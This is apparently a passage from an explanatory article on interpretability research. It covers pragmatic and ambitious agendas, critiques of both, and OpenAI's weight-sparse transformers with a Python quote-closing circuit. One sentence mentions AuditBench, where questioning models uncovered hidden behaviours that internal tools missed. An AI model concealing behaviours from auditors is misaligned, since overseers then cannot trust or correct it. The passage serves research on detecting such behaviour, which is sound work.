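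Some researchers think this standard would discourage the most important discoveries. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that major scientific advances often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Others replied that most progress comes from small practical improvements. The DeepMind team allows exploratory work, but aims to limit each exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test its findings. That limit would suit a new probing experiment better than developing a new theory of neural networks.

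*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more narrowly that interpretability methods, which require extra work, have to compete on practical tasks with tools that don't use the model's internals. Researchers may then continue only the work that scores well, even if it explains little. The comparison is still necessary, because plain questioning in AuditBench often found hidden behaviours that internal tools missed. But a score for finding a behaviour does not measure how well someone understands its cause.

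In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends trying to understand networks fully. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. A complete explanation may still be too long for anyone to follow, because a large model learns so much detail about the world. Understanding one important mechanism thoroughly is a more modest goal and could be useful on its own.

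### Training models to have simpler circuits

Gao's main evidence comes from weight-sparse transformers, which OpenAI introduced in November 2025. Nearly every neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to many others, but OpenAI trained these models with almost all their weights at zero, so each neuron could have only a few connections. Unlike an SAE, which looks for simple features in an existing model, this method changes the model itself.

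One circuit closes strings in Python code, where a string must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the model, one component detects a quotation mark and another identifies whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These few parts still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the connections between these parts.

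According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the circuits are often simple enough for someone to understand fully in a day's work. Like other circuits made of a model's own neurons, they need no error nodes. Neuronpedia has a public viewer for one of the models, so outsiders can inspect that model's circuits.

Gao also describes two important limits. The tests replace components outside a circuit with their average activity, which is less rigorous than full causal scrubbing. And neurons or connections picked at random from the whole model are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits, so a person who understands how the model closes quotations may not understand most of its other behavior.

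The models are also far smaller and less capable than frontier models, and training them with so few connections is inefficient. Gao thinks that better measures of interpretability could lead to a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The DeepMind team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

Researchers could instead explain only a small part of an existing model, with less compute. They would train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of the ordinary model. They could then change a component in the sparse model and test whether the corresponding change in the ordinary model has the same effect. The bridges would need the same scrutiny as other maps between networks, because a bridge that is too flexible could do some of the computation itself.
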